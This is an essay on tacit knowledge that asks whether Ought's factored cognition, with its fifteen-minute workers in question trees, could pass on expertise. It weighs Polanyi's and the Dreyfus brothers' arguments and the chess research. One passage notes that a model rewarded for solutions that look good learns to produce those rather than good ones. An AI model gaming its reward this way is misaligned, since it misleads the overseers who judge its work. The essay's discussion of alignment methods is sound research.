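# Tacit Knowledge and Whether Expertise Can Be Passed Through Written Questions

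## How a question tree works and what it asks of written language

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that shows in what a person does or judges but that the person has not put into words, or cannot. For example, someone may hear a friend say hello on the telephone and know at once that something is wrong, though few people could say which features of the voice revealed that. Explicit knowledge is knowledge set down in words, symbols or diagrams that a prepared reader can use. A bus timetable is an example, though its reader has to know that "Sat" means Saturday. Know-how is knowing how to do something, such as tying a shoelace, rather than knowing that something is the case.

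Know-how and tacit knowledge overlap but are not the same. A mechanic may be able to state every step of changing a wheel, so her know-how is largely explicit, whereas most people who tie their shoes every day would write poor instructions for it. The definition of tacit knowledge also covers two different situations. The expert may never have been asked, in which case a good question may be enough to get the knowledge onto paper, or the expert may be unable to say, in which case further questions may not help. Much of the argument about expertise concerns which situation holds in a given case.

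Philosophers and sociologists have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether expertise can be passed on in writing, mostly with craftsmen, scientists and apprentices in mind. In 2018 the research non-profit Ought was working on a proposal that gives the question an unusually strict form.

### The workspace and the tree

Factored cognition is a proposal for solving a hard problem by splitting it into small, mostly independent written tasks, each done by a person who does not see the whole. Ought's *Factored Cognition* opens with a thought experiment. A capable person with a computer can answer many questions in fifteen minutes, but she cannot learn enough in that time to answer one about an area of physics she has never heard of. The thought experiment then gives her a hundred assistants, each as able as she is and with fifteen minutes of their own, who work so fast that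 their answers arrive immediately. Each assistant also gets a hundred assistants. These two levels provide 10,100 helpers and about 2,500 hours of labour, more than most people work in a year. It is an open question what those hours can achieve when no one works for more than fifteen minutes.

Andreas Stuhlmüller, who presented the project for Ought in 2018, described its basic unit as a workspace. In each workspace, one person has a short time to make progress on one question. She can write notes on a scratchpad, send a reply, or ask subquestions. Each subquestion opens a new workspace where a different person can do the same, so the questions branch into a tree.

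Workers cannot see one another's workspaces. A worker learns about the rest of the problem only through the wording of her question and the answers to her own subquestions. Ought wanted this isolation because when one person works on a problem for a month, much of what she comes to understand stays in her head, where nobody can inspect it. Strangers who each work for fifteen minutes have no time to build up such private understanding, so whatever they have collectively worked out must be in the record.

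Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* uses the example of multiplying 351 × 5019. The worker at the top sees the question and empty spaces for subquestions and her reply. She asks, "What is 300 × 5019?" and another worker, who doesn't know why she is asking, returns 1,505,700. She asks for 50 × 5019 and gets 250,950. She needs no help with the remaining 1 × 5019. She then asks someone to add the three numbers, receives 1,761,669 and sends that as her answer. Any of her helpers could have split their part further, for instance by working out 3 × 5019 and putting two zeros on the end.

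Multiplication works well in a question tree because schools already teach it as a written procedure. The worker at the top needs a rule for splitting the problem, but that rule is explicit knowledge. Each subquestion, such as "What is 300 × 5019?", fits on one line and can be understood without the original problem.

Without some limit a tree could grow forever, so each workspace has a budget. A worker who asks a subquestion decides how much of her own budget the helper may use, and she keeps whatever is left over. She therefore has to guess how hard a question is before she knows much about it. The version with no limit is called HCH, a name from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", and the name contains itself because each person in the tree consults another tree of the same kind.

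The remaining part of a question tree is the pointer, a reference in a message to a larger object that the reader can open a piece at a time. A question about why a character crashed the car makes no sense without the novel, but nobody can read a pasted-in novel in fifteen minutes. With a pointer, a worker summarising a book sees only a marker for it. Opening the marker shows her the first sentence and another marker for the rest, which she can keep opening or pass to somebody else unread. Ought points out that workers with subquestions and pointers can together carry out any computation that a computer can. So if a tree fails at a problem, the workers could have followed the right procedure, but nobody was able to find it by combining short tasks.

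### What the messages have to carry

Each question has to make sense to a stranger, and each answer has to be usable by someone who did none of the work behind it. The answer should also make clear how reliable it is, because a mistake low in the tree affects the answers above it unless someone higher up is careful enough to catch it.

Follow-up questions are also awkward. In conversation, a puzzled listener can ask the same speaker again. Ought's workers leave after fifteen minutes and do not return, so a follow-up goes to someone new, who reads the record of the earlier exchange and tries to continue from it. Anything the previous worker understood but did not write down is lost. The same happens when workers take turns on a single question and leave notes for the next person.

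Longer messages would make the task easier. Most questions and answers in Ought's early illustrations were one or two sentences long, partly because short messages are easier to automate and leave less room for certain security problems. Stuhlmüller expected the right length to be at least a little longer, and wanted experiments with people to settle it. Ought had begun such experiments by late 2018, though its *Progress update* (2018) describes them as only exploratory.

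### Why anyone would work this way

A question tree would take far too much labor to be a practical way for people to get things done. Ought's interest in it came from machine learning. Its paper *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* describes problems with two obvious ways of training a model on hard intellectual work. Developers can train it on example solutions, but then it is limited by the quality of the solutions people can produce. Or they can reward it for solutions that look good, but then it learns to produce those, and for hard enough problems they are not necessarily good.

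Another approach is to break the work into small recorded steps, because a person can judge a small step even when she cannot judge the final result. The later tutorial version of Ought's *Factored Cognition* (2022) contrasts process-based systems, where people supervise the steps of the reasoning, with outcome-based systems, where they supervise only the final result.

Christiano proposed the training scheme behind this, which he called iterated distillation and amplification. A person does one step of a task with help from several copies of a fast model. Developers then train the model to reproduce quickly what she and the copies produced together slowly. Copies of the improved model help in the next round, and so on. If this works, the model comes to approximate the answers that the huge tree would have given, without anyone having to build it. The scheme depends on people being able to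 break long thinking into short steps, so Ought studied that part separately.

Researchers have since had language models split questions into subquestions too. *Question decomposition improves the faithfulness of model generated reasoning* tested this as a way to make a model's stated reasoning a better guide to how it reached its answer.

### A problem from the middle of the textbook

Multiplication is an easy case for factored cognition. Stuhlmüller thought the method would have particular difficulty with problems for which people normally learn concepts over a long period, such as an exercise from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches that page has read the earlier chapters and solved many simpler exercises, while a worker with fifteen minutes starts the exercise without that preparation.

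Suppose the book is about algebra and the exercise asks for a proof that every subgroup of a cyclic group is cyclic. The worker can get the definitions from her helpers. One tells her that a group is a set with a way of combining its members that obeys a few rules. Another tells her that every member of a cyclic group comes from repeating a single member or its reverse, and a third that a subgroup is a group inside another group. She can also use pointers to the earlier chapters to look up anything the student has read.

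The student, though, has been working with cyclic groups for weeks. She knows the clock face well, where adding hours takes you round the dial and repeating a step of one reaches every hour. She has noticed that the hours 3, 6, 9 and 12 form a subgroup made by repeating a step of three, and that the clock's other subgroups also come from repeating a single step. When she meets the exercise, she already suspects that she should take the smallest step in the subgroup and show that every other member is a multiple of it. If some member were not, dividing it by the smallest step would leave a remainder, and that remainder would be a smaller step in the subgroup, which is impossible.

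A stranger who has the definitions could check that argument in a few minutes, but the fifteen-minute worker lacks the suspicion that led to it. The student easily recalls examples, has a sense of which definitions matter for this sort of question, and has some feeling for when an attempt is going nowhere. These abilities aren't written in the earlier chapters, though the student developed them by working through those chapters.

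Stuhlmüller thought a tree would have to replace this intuitive process with an explicit one, but he said he didn't know exactly how. He tentatively suggested that workers could turn the relevant parts of the book into detailed written representations of meaning, linked by pointers, so that others could later ask whether one proposition implies another. He acknowledged that this resembled "good old-fashioned AI", the older research programme of writing intelligence out as symbols and rules, which he thought had failed. He thought Ought had an advantage because it could use procedures requiring an enormous amount of work, since a trained model would stand in for the tree. People still disagree about whether that is enough.

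### Where the expertise comes from

A worker with limited context knows little about the task but may know a great deal about the world. The standard worker in Ought's scheme has a degree in computer science, wants to help, and may have had some instruction beforehand. She also speaks a language fluently and has spent decades among people and objects. One sample task that Ought considers easy for her is to give a quick impression of how similar two proposed ideas are. This judgement is highly tacit, because she can make it in seconds but would struggle to justify it. Factored cognition therefore still uses plenty of tacit knowledge, but it excludes the kind a person builds up over one long task.

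Designers can get expertise into a tree in three ways, which make different demands on writing. Consulting is asking a worker who has the skill for a judgement. Extracting is getting an expert to state the skill so that others can apply it. Rebuilding is having non-experts work the skill out from source material. Judging whether bread dough is ready for the oven shows how they differ.

A question tree can consult a baker only if one of its workers is a baker. When someone asks her whether the dough is ready, she can press it with a finger and say yes without describing her skill or passing it on. The difficulty is getting the dough to her. If the system carries only text, someone beside the bowl has to describe the dough, and may leave out exactly what a baker would have noticed. A photograph behind a pointer would help, although she still couldn't press the dough.

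Extraction starts with asking the same baker a different question, "How can you tell?" She might answer that you press a floured finger into the dough and watch the dent. If the dent springs back at once, the dough needs longer. If it fills slowly and leaves a slight mark, the dough is ready. If it does not fill at all, the dough has stood too long. Anyone can now try the test, but a novice has to decide how slow "slowly" is, and the baker may allow for a cold kitchen or a different flour without noticing. In that case her instructions are sincere but incomplete, and neither she nor the novice can tell from the text that something is missing.

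Rebuilding does not require a baker. Workers might receive pointers to a book on bread chemistry and a bakery's records of temperatures, rising times and finished loaves. One worker looks up how yeast responds to warmth, others go through the records entry by entry, and others compare the good loaves with the bad. They might find a rule that the bakery's staff never use, such as baking when a sample of dough in a marked jar has grown by a certain proportion. The records have to contain enough to support such a rule, and someone has to think to ask about volume.

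Ought leans towards rebuilding expertise rather than consulting people who already have it. A fluent speaker can tell at once whether two sentences contradict each other, so a question tree could ask one, but this fails if none of the workers knows the language. As an alternative, Stuhlmüller sketched a method in which workers assemble a sentence's meaning from the meanings of its parts, relying as little as possible on their own fluency. He conceded that finding such a breakdown is much harder than judging the sentences. Ought's simplifying assumption that all workers share the same background knowledge also favours rebuilding, since it leaves no specialist to consult.

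A tree succeeds if its final answer is as good as the expert's would have been, even if every worker in it remains a novice. Ought pointed out that if trees could match any other method on every problem, then any task that people now spend years learning could be done without that learning. It added that one may reasonably expect this to be false. Because a tree is judged by its answer, evidence that novices cannot learn to bake from a manual does not show that a thousand of them, with the manual and the bakery's records, would give the wrong answer about one particular bowl of dough.

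## Polanyi: skills rest on clues we do not attend to

Michael Polanyi thought that all skill is to some degree like that of a baker who allows for a cold kitchen without noticing. He was a Hungarian-born chemist with a medical degree who moved to Manchester in 1933 and exchanged his chair in chemistry for one in social studies in 1948. He objected to the ideal of science as knowledge that people could write out in full. His alternative, as he put it in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), was that "we can know more than we can tell." He had already worked out the theory at length in *Personal Knowledge* (1958) and more briefly in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), an article in a physics journal.

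### Attending from one thing to another

Someone hammering a nail watches the nail. She also feels the handle against her palm and uses that feeling to guide the next stroke, but she does not attend to the feeling itself. In Polanyi's terms, she has focal awareness of the nail and subsidiary awareness of the feeling in her palm.

Learning to use a stick shows how a sensation becomes subsidiary. A person using a stick to find his way blindfold for the first time feels it jerk against his hand. As he learns to interpret the jerks, he begins to feel the end of the stick knocking against things. He still depends on the pressure in his hand, but he now experiences it as an object some way in front of him. Polanyi calls what a clue contributes to the whole its meaning, so the meaning of a jerk might be a doorstep.

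Subsidiary awareness can be fully conscious. A skier racing down a slope is intensely aware of his body, though he could not explain how he keeps his balance. Subsidiary awareness can also be unconscious. Polanyi cites an experiment by Hefferline and colleagues in which people learned to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscle twitch too slight for them to feel.

Recognising a face has the same structure. We rely on the features to see the person, but usually cannot say which ones. Almost any description we give of a friend would fit millions of other people. The British police of Polanyi's day got better descriptions by having witnesses pick the closest matches from a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features. Even then, the resulting composite was only one clue among others. When investigators showed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs photographs of Gold, a man they suspected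 was his accomplice, he hesitated. He recognised Gold only when they showed him a film of the man walking about.

Polanyi's fullest example, in *Personal Knowledge*, is a medical student learning to read chest X-rays. The student stands in a dark room while a radiologist comments on the shadows on a screen. At first he sees the heart, the ribs and some blotches between them, and the experts seem to be making things up. Over weeks of listening and looking at new cases, he stops noticing the ribs and begins to see the lungs, and later he can make out scars, old infections and signs of acute disease. The radiologist's words begin to make sense at the same time as the pictures. Polanyi thought neither could happen without the other, since the student needs the pictures to understand the vocabulary and the vocabulary to know what to look for.

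### Why attending to a clue destroys its meaning

Polanyi wrote, "When we focus our attention wholly on a particular, we destroy its meaning." If you say the word "table" twenty times while attending to the sound and the movement of your lips, it eventually stops meaning anything. Similarly, a pianist who switches her attention from the piece to her fingers gets confused and may have to stop.

Polanyi's claim that attending to clues disrupts a skill follows partly from his definitions. If a clue's meaning is its contribution to something else a person is attending to, then it has no meaning for her while she attends to the clue alone. The rest is a psychological claim, and the disruption can be partial. A pianist can notice that her wrist is tense and keep playing. Polanyi allows for this, since he thinks attending to the elements of a skill impairs the performance and would paralyse it only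 if the attention were complete.

The loss is also temporary, and repeating the word "table" does not make anyone forget what a table is. Polanyi thought that examining the parts of a skill or a face could deepen a person's understanding of it, provided she then put them back together. He accepted that motion studies, which break a physical skill into its component movements, could help in training, but a learner who had mastered each movement would still have to discover how to combine them.

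### The bicycle formula

Polanyi used cycling to show that a correct statement of how a skill works may not give anyone the skill. A rider who starts to fall to the right turns the handlebars to the right. The bicycle then follows a curve, and from the rider's point of view a centrifugal force pushes her back to the left. On a steady curve the two effects balance when

tan θ = v² / (gR)

where θ is the angle of lean, v is the speed, R is the radius of the curve and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 metres per second, a rider leaning five degrees needs a curve with a radius of about 29 metres. At half that speed she needs one of about 7 metres, because the radius depends on the square of the speed.

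Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and a physicist who knows it may be unable to ride. Polanyi pointed out that no rider could adjust her path by calculating the ratio, and he thought one who did would fall off anyway, because the rule omits other factors that matter in practice. For example, a rider who leans slightly too far on a steady curve keeps falling unless she tightens the curve, so she has to correct herself continually. An ordinary bicycle makes some of these corrections for her, because its front wheel tends to turn towards the side the frame is leaning to.

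The formula is still useful for other purposes. It explains why bicycles wobble at low speed, and an engineer designing a cycle track could use it to work out how far riders will lean on a bend. A tree of workers who had never ridden a bicycle could use the formula to answer the same question, and a champion cyclist's sense of balance would not help them much.

### Three meanings of "cannot tell"

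Polanyi's phrase "cannot tell" can mean that a performer cannot attend to the clues while performing, that she cannot list them even afterwards, or that nobody could ever state them. He does not always say when he switches between these claims, and they have very different consequences for a question tree.

Suppose a baker can attend to her clues, but not while she is using them. Consulting her works as before, because a worker who asks whether the dough is ready wants her to attend to the dough. Extracting her skill takes longer, but she could have someone film her baking, then watch the film and describe what her hands were doing. This might not fit into fifteen minutes, but that is a scheduling problem. The claim has no bearing on rebuilding, since workers going through a bakery's records are not baking.

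Extraction is harder if the baker cannot list the clues at all. Polanyi describes an experiment by Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave them an electric shock after certain ones. The participants came to anticipate the shock when those syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables they were, they named the wrong ones. A baker in this position would still judge dough well, so a tree could consult her, but a worker who asked how she did it might get a sincere answer that was wrong. Rebuilding could still succeed, because anyone with a record of the syllables and the shocks could have found which syllables brought the shock without questioning the participants. In a similar experiment, some participants noticed the connection themselves and began avoiding the shocks on purpose.

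If nobody could ever state the clues, extraction would always fall short, however good the questions, and workers who studied the bakery's records could not write down what the baker goes by either. The tree could still include a step for asking her, or it might reach the right answer by a different rule, such as the one about the marked jar. Ruling that out would require showing that no method people can write down gives the right answer, and Polanyi's examples do not show this.

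Polanyi had a stronger argument that something always goes unstated. Any written rule uses general words, and someone has to recognise what they apply to. The baker's rule mentions a dent that fills "slowly". She could replace "slowly" with a number of seconds, but the novice would still have to recognise when the dent had filled. She could define that too, but he would then have to apply the words of the definition. Polanyi made this point about the concept of a man. Individual men differ in every particular, and listing the features they share does not help, because those features also vary from man to man. He concluded that people form and apply concepts by relying on many clues at once, as they do in seeing, and that no explicit procedure can fully replace this process.

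His argument about anatomy is less convincing. In *Personal Knowledge* he imagines that all human bodies are identical and that a student has a map of one made from a thousand thin slices. Polanyi grants that the slices fully determine where every organ lies, but says the student would not know the arrangement until he had put them together in his imagination. This is true of a surgeon, who has to know what is behind an artery while operating. But the slices already contain the information. A group of workers could trace a needle's path through the relevant slices, one slice each, and report what it would hit, even if none of them could picture the inside of a body.

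### What words can do, and what the learner has to add

Polanyi thought language had some use in passing on skill. He attributed humans' intellectual superiority over other animals almost entirely to language, and he valued books, maps and formulae because they let people rearrange what they know and see it from new points of view.

Polanyi thought that written rules for a skill could provide at most maxims, which are rules that help only someone who can fit them into a practical grasp of the activity. For example, an apprentice baker who has handled dough for a month can use the floured-finger test to sharpen her judgement, while a person who has never touched dough may not know how hard to press. He thought maxims could guide an art but could never replace the practical knowledge needed to use them.

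Naming something while pointing at it can convey more, and the radiologist taught the student this way. But when she points at a shadow and says "scar", the student still has to work out which aspect of the shadow she means and what would count as another scar. Polanyi wrote that a learner who manages this has discovered for himself "something we have not been able to tell him". In his view, all teaching of skills depends on this effort by the pupil.

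This condition is hard for a worker with limited context to meet. Polanyi's student needed weeks of listening and a supply of fresh cases. A worker with fifteen minutes could follow a pointer to a chest X-ray and read an expert's notes on it, but she would probably be about where the student was on his first day. If she were already a radiologist, the same notes might be all she needed. So whether a message passes on a skill depends heavily on what else its reader has seen.

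### Do his examples show that anything is beyond writing?

A critic can accept nearly everything Polanyi says about performers and still deny that it limits what writing can teach. The first two claims are about the expert, so other people could still observe her, study the records and write down what they find. A skill would be beyond written transfer only if nobody could ever state the clues, and most of Polanyi's examples do not support that claim. Physicists can explain much of how cyclists balance, even though cyclists cannot, and the experimenters could name the syllables that the people who received the shocks could not.

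His examples from industry have the same weakness. In Hungary he watched a new machine for blowing electric lamp bulbs fail for a year to produce a single flawless bulb, while an identical machine worked well in Germany. This suggests that the German operators knew something the Hungarians did not, but it does not show whether anyone had tried to write it down. He also mocked scientists' efforts to reproduce a Stradivarius violin with microscopes, chemistry and electronics. This comes closer to a test of rebuilding, because the maker is dead and nobody can question him, but repeated failure shows only that the task is hard.

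Polanyi sometimes made the more modest claim that scientists still rely on connoisseurship, meaning a trained eye or palate, only because nobody has managed to replace it with a measurement. That leaves open the possibility that somebody will. Elsewhere he was much firmer. Walter Gulick, who edited an anthology of Polanyi's work, quotes him in *Glossary of Polanyi's Terminology* as calling connoisseurship a feat that "cannot ever be fully specified in terms of explicit rules".

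The Norwegian philosopher Harald Grimen raised a version of this objection. Yu Zhenhua sets it out and answers it in the Polanyi Society's *Tradition & Discovery* (2003–2004). Grimen read Polanyi as saying mainly that performers cannot put their background knowledge into words during the performance. On this reading, they could do so later, or other people could do it for them. Grimen still thought that some knowledge is beyond words in principle, such as knowledge of what a colour looks like or how a movement goes. He thought that a person could not acquire it from descriptions alone, although others could show it in action. The sociologist Harry Collins later revised Polanyi's account by distinguishing the reasons why knowledge goes unsaid.

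Yu replies that Polanyi held both views. In Yu's reading, Polanyi regarded language as a tool, and using any tool takes skill. Marks on paper mean nothing until someone uses them to mean something or reads them with understanding, and both abilities are tacit. If a writer tried to explain them, her readers would need the same abilities to understand the explanation. Polanyi therefore thought that all explicit knowledge rests on tacit knowledge, however much people write down.

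I think Yu is right about what Polanyi believed, but the reply is not enough to make the case against factored cognition. It applies to every text, even a bus timetable, which people use without difficulty because they can already read and know what a bus is. Ought's workers can read too. Polanyi's argument shows that a tree made only of rules, with nobody to understand them, would not work, but nobody has proposed such a tree. We cannot use it to work out which skills a fluent stranger could apply from written instructions.

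Other defenders put less weight on language and more on first-hand experience. Cannon, in *Construing Polanyi's Tacit Knowing as Knowing by Acquaintance*, compares tacit knowledge to knowing Chicago rather than knowing a lot about it. He accepts that people can specify some of the clues they rely on, others only with difficulty, and the rest perhaps not at all. The organisation theorist Tsoukas (2002) is stricter, and holds that people can only display tacit knowledge in what they do and cannot convert it into another form. Both may be right that reading about Chicago is no substitute for living there, but a stranger with a good map and the bus routes can still answer many questions about the city, sometimes better than a resident who has never needed them.

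## Dreyfus: experts stop following rules

Polanyi's maxims help only people who already have some grasp of an activity. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, developed a theory of how a learner becomes able to use maxims and later stops needing them. They first set it out in *A Five-Stage Model of the Mental Activities Involved in Directed Skill Acquisition* (1980), a report for the US Air Force with examples from flying, chess and foreign languages. Their book *Mind over Machine* (1986) presented the theory to general readers.

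### From rules to cases

The Dreyfuses thought that adults who learn from an instructor start with a few general rules and end with an enormous stock of particular cases. This reverses the common view that beginners see particular cases and gradually work out general rules from them. Dreyfus (2004) follows a driver through the stages in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*.

| Stage | What she notices | How she decides | How involved she is |
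|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Things anyone can recognise, such as the speedometer needle reaching 10 | Applies a rule: shift to second gear at 10 | Detached |
| Advanced beginner | Also things she knows from examples, such as an engine that sounds as if it is racing | Applies a maxim: shift up when the engine races | Detached |
| Competent | Mainly what matters to the plan she has chosen, such as her speed on an exit ramp | Works out whether she is going too fast, then what to do about it | Detached when deciding, but the result matters to her |
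| Proficient | Feels at once that she is going too fast | Works out whether to brake or ease off the accelerator | Involved in the situation, detached when choosing a response |
| Expert | Feels at once that she is going too fast | Her foot moves to the brake without her comparing alternatives | Involved throughout |

The novice needs almost no experience, because her instructor has picked out features that she can already recognise. The advanced beginner needs to have heard some engines. Dreyfus thought that no list of features could capture the sound of a straining engine, and that she has to learn it from a few well-chosen examples.

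By the third stage the learner recognises too many things to attend to them all, so she chooses a plan and ignores whatever is irrelevant to it. Nobody can give her a reliable rule for choosing the plan, and she begins to feel responsible when it goes wrong. Dreyfus thought she would not progress without this feeling. He cites Patricia Benner's research on student nurses, which found that those who avoided emotional involvement stopped developing and eventually burned out trying to keep track of all the rules.

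The brothers changed the stages over time. The 1980 report has no advanced beginner stage and ends with mastery, in which an expert becomes so absorbed that she stops monitoring her own performance. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (2021), a later restatement, includes both the advanced beginner and mastery stages. These changes don't affect the main claim, but they suggest that the boundaries between stages are a convenient way of dividing up a gradual process.

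### Why the list of exceptions never ends

Suppose a learner always shifts into second gear at ten miles an hour. On a hill, or with a heavy load, the car may stall. Her instructor can add both exceptions to the rule, but then he has to say how steep the hill must be, how heavy the load must be, and whether a strong headwind counts. The original rule was correct if other things were equal, but he had not said what those things were. The Dreyfuses thought that nobody could list them all, because the situations a driver meets differ in subtle ways and are too numerous to name or define.

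This problem differs from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's regress, in which applying any rule takes a skill that the rule does not supply. A learner could apply the gear rule perfectly and still stall the car.

The argument is strongest against a manual that has to cover every case in advance. A driver about to set off needs only the exceptions that apply to this car on this road, and there may be just two. But she has to notice them, and the Dreyfuses thought people learn to do this from experience. An expert has met so many situations that a new one seems similar to some she has dealt with before, and she responds as she did then. Dreyfus cites an estimate that an expert chess player can distinguish about 100,000 types of position.

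If this is right, it explains why experts disappoint people who ask them for rules. Edward Feigenbaum was a leading developer of expert systems, programs that reason from facts and rules of thumb collected from specialists. When he suggested a rule to an expert, the expert would agree and then say that anyone who had seen enough patients, or enough rocks, would know it wasn't true. Feigenbaum complained that at this point "knowledge threatens to become ten thousand special cases."

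In *From Socrates to Expert Systems*, Dreyfus and Dreyfus suggested that an expert's knowledge might consist of special cases. Feigenbaum thought that experts once learned rules and now use them without attention, as adults do when they tie their shoes. If he is right, patient questioning might recover the rules, but on the Dreyfuses' view the expert no longer has them. The brothers admitted that they could not rule out unconscious rules in principle, but said there was "not a shred of experimental evidence" for them.

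Experts who are pressed for rules usually do supply some. Dreyfus (1981), in *Formal Models vs. Human Situational Understanding*, describes what happens when someone tries to build a mathematical model of an experienced executive's judgement:

- If the modeller asks her which factors matter, she has to drop back to the thinking of a proficient performer, because she normally sees what to do without listing factors.
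- If he asks which factors would matter in some future situation, she has to reason it out, and the model will represent merely competent understanding.
- If he includes as many factors as possible, the model will behave like an advanced beginner.
- If he allows only objective factors, he should expect the results of a novice.

So the harder the modeller tries to get something that a stranger could apply, the less expertise he ends up with.

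Dreyfus thought that experts have similar trouble when they get a description instead of the situation itself. An experienced driver reacts almost automatically on the road, but given only the speed, visibility and road condition, she cannot accurately work out how she would react. He expected readers who drive to recognise this and did not report an experiment on it.

### The evidence the brothers offered

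Much of their evidence consists of people's descriptions of learning. They drew on interviews with pilots and on the ethnographer David Sudnow's account of teaching himself to improvise jazz. In the 1981 paper, Stuart Dreyfus asked readers to compare the stages with their own skills and to accept his conclusions only if the descriptions matched their experience. He conceded that introspection is unreliable about which facts and rules a person has learned, but he thought people could still tell whether they were calculating or simply responding.

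The brothers distrusted laboratory experiments because artificial tasks remove the familiarity that skilled people depend on. They cited research on judges who, in a laboratory, followed the published guidelines for bail and sentencing, but in real courtrooms relied heavily on recommendations from attorneys and probation officers.

They did use one laboratory result. The psychologist Peter Wason showed people four cards marked A, D, 4 and 7, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. He asked which cards they would have to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The answer is A and 7, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule, but very few people see this straight away. In a later experiment, 24 people imagined they were postal workers checking whether every sealed letter had a fivepenny stamp.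 This problem has the same logical form, and 22 of them solved it, while only 7 solved a version with arbitrary symbols.

The result is good evidence that familiarity helps people reason, but weaker evidence that they reason without rules. As Dreyfus acknowledged, experience might also have given them a logical understanding they could not put into words.

For a more direct test, the brothers had Julio Kaplan, an international master, play chess against a slightly weaker master-level player at five seconds a move while adding numbers he heard at about one per second. Kaplan more than held his own over a series of games, and Dreyfus concluded that he was playing well without time to see problems or construct plans.

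Gobet and Chassy, in *Expertise and Intuition*, object that the published description does not make clear how far apart the two players were in strength, whether Kaplan played differently when he wasn't adding, or whether the set-up affected his opponent. They cite larger, controlled experiments by Robbins and colleagues, in which players chose substantially worse moves while doing a second task that occupied the part of working memory responsible for control. Those experiments used tactical positions, where exact calculation matters most, so Kaplan could in theory have won on strategy alone. Gobet and Chassy, who are both chess masters, think this unlikely because nearly every game at that level has moments when tactics are crucial.

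The brothers also pointed to the record of programs that followed experts' rules. Arthur Samuel collected rules from checkers masters and wrote a program to apply them. The program once beat a state champion, who then won six games against it by mail. After 35 years of work, Samuel said it could beat any amateur but only give better players a good contest. The Dreyfuses thought such programs typically become usefully competent but don't match the people who supplied the rules. Samuel blamed the experts for not knowing enough about their own thinking. The program's record fits either explanation, because it would have fallen short whether the masters had no further rules or had failed to report them.

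### Chunks, templates and calculation

Gobet and Chassy agree with the Dreyfuses that experts often see the answer very quickly. In one study they cite, a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of chess problems within ten seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5 per cent. But the Dreyfuses thought the expert recognises the position as a whole that he cannot break into parts, whereas Gobet and Chassy think he recognises parts of it.

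The Dreyfuses' account builds on the work of Herbert Simon, who thought that experts have the same limited short-term memory as everyone else but have learned many patterns, or chunks. In chess, a chunk is a familiar group of pieces, and some chunks are linked to moves worth considering. An arrangement of pawns near the king might suggest an attack in which the player gives up a bishop. The Dreyfuses objected that a position contains several chunks, which may suggest different moves, and that Simon did not explain how the player chooses between them.

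Template theory, which Gobet developed with Simon, adds larger patterns with a fixed core and some open slots, which the player fills with details of the position in front of him. A program called CHREST learns chunks and templates by moving a simulated eye over positions from master games, without a person selecting the patterns. Its eye rests on a square for 272 milliseconds on average, compared with 260 for human masters.

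If masters do store something like CHREST's chunks, much of their skill can be written down. CHREST records a chunk as a list of pieces and their squares, which anyone who knows chess notation can read. Template theory also assumes that people are unaware of how they learn and recognise patterns, so asking a grandmaster would not produce the list. But a researcher with enough records of games could produce one, as the program does. CHREST's match with human eye movements and memory does not prove that masters store the same patterns, and patterns alone don't make a strong player. CHUMP, a related program that chose moves purely by recognising patterns, played poorly because it could not look ahead.

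Scholars have long disputed how much experts look ahead. In *Mind over Machine* the brothers wrote that when things are going normally, "experts don't solve problems and don't make decisions". Gobet took this to mean that experts neither search through possible moves nor think analytically. In *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*, Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) called this reading a caricature. They pointed out that the book describes a chess master who senses an opportunity, works through a sequence of moves, and then judges the resulting positions by intuition.

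Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, answered that the book also says an expert's deliberation does not require calculation, but never explains when each statement applies. He relied on the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had chess players think aloud while they chose a move. Every published transcript contains search, including those for a fairly ordinary position that reminded several players of ones they knew.

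Gobet has the stronger argument about chess. In 1981 Stuart Dreyfus replied to de Groot's findings by saying that masters play almost as well at ten seconds a move, so their calculations cannot be crucial. Gobet and Chassy cite a study in which results in speed chess, at about five seconds a move, share 81 per cent of their variance with ordinary ratings. This seems to support Dreyfus, but it shows only that the same people tend to win at both speeds, and everyone could be playing worse at the faster one. Other studies find that players do get worse when they have less time to think, although grandmasters remain fairly strong. Gobet concludes in *Concepts without intuition lose the game* that chess expertise combines intuition with deliberate search.

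Computers have raised more problems for the theory. Gobet and Chassy note that Hubert Dreyfus thought programs relying on search could not reach expert level in games as complex as chess, but Deep Blue later beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Computer searches of simple endgames have also exposed mistakes in human intuition. With a king and queen against a king and rook, world-class grandmasters took on average four times as long to win as the best line of play required.

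Stuart Dreyfus said in 1981 that computers could already play chess quite well by brute force because the location of each piece completely describes a position and the rules are exact. He expected no such success in business, where people have to decide which facts are relevant before they can calculate anything.

### Outside chess

Gobet and Chassy point to physics as an exception to the idea that learners move from the abstract to the concrete. Physics experts solve problems using deep, abstract principles, while novices work with concrete surface features. Gobet and Chassy also note that a person can be an expert in one part of a field and much less fluent in another. The Dreyfuses accepted this, but it makes anyone's stage hard to determine.

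The model has still been popular in medicine. According to the review *Skill progression models in emergency medicine training*, work on teaching emergency procedures cites it more often than any other theoretical framework, though the model gives no concrete guidance on how closely to supervise learners at each stage. Its popularity with teachers is some evidence that the description feels accurate, but little evidence that experienced clinicians' intuitions are correct.

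Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, argue that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on whether the environment is predictable and whether the person has had the chance to learn its patterns. Chess meets both conditions, but a manager may make only a few big decisions in a decade and never find out whether the alternatives would have been better. Stuart Dreyfus recognised this problem. He took it as an axiom that experienced managers make better decisions than new ones, and said that if the successful ones were just lucky, his conclusions about modelling them would be unjustified.

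### What the model predicts for a tree of beginners

Ought's workers resemble the Dreyfuses' novices on problems outside their own experience. They leave before they have seen many cases and never find out whether their answers worked, so they cannot have the successes and failures that the Dreyfuses thought a learner needs. The Dreyfus model therefore predicts that a tree working from an expert's stated rules will do better than a beginner but level off at about competence, however many workers it has. Researchers have compared groups of people following rules with single experts, so this prediction is partly testable.

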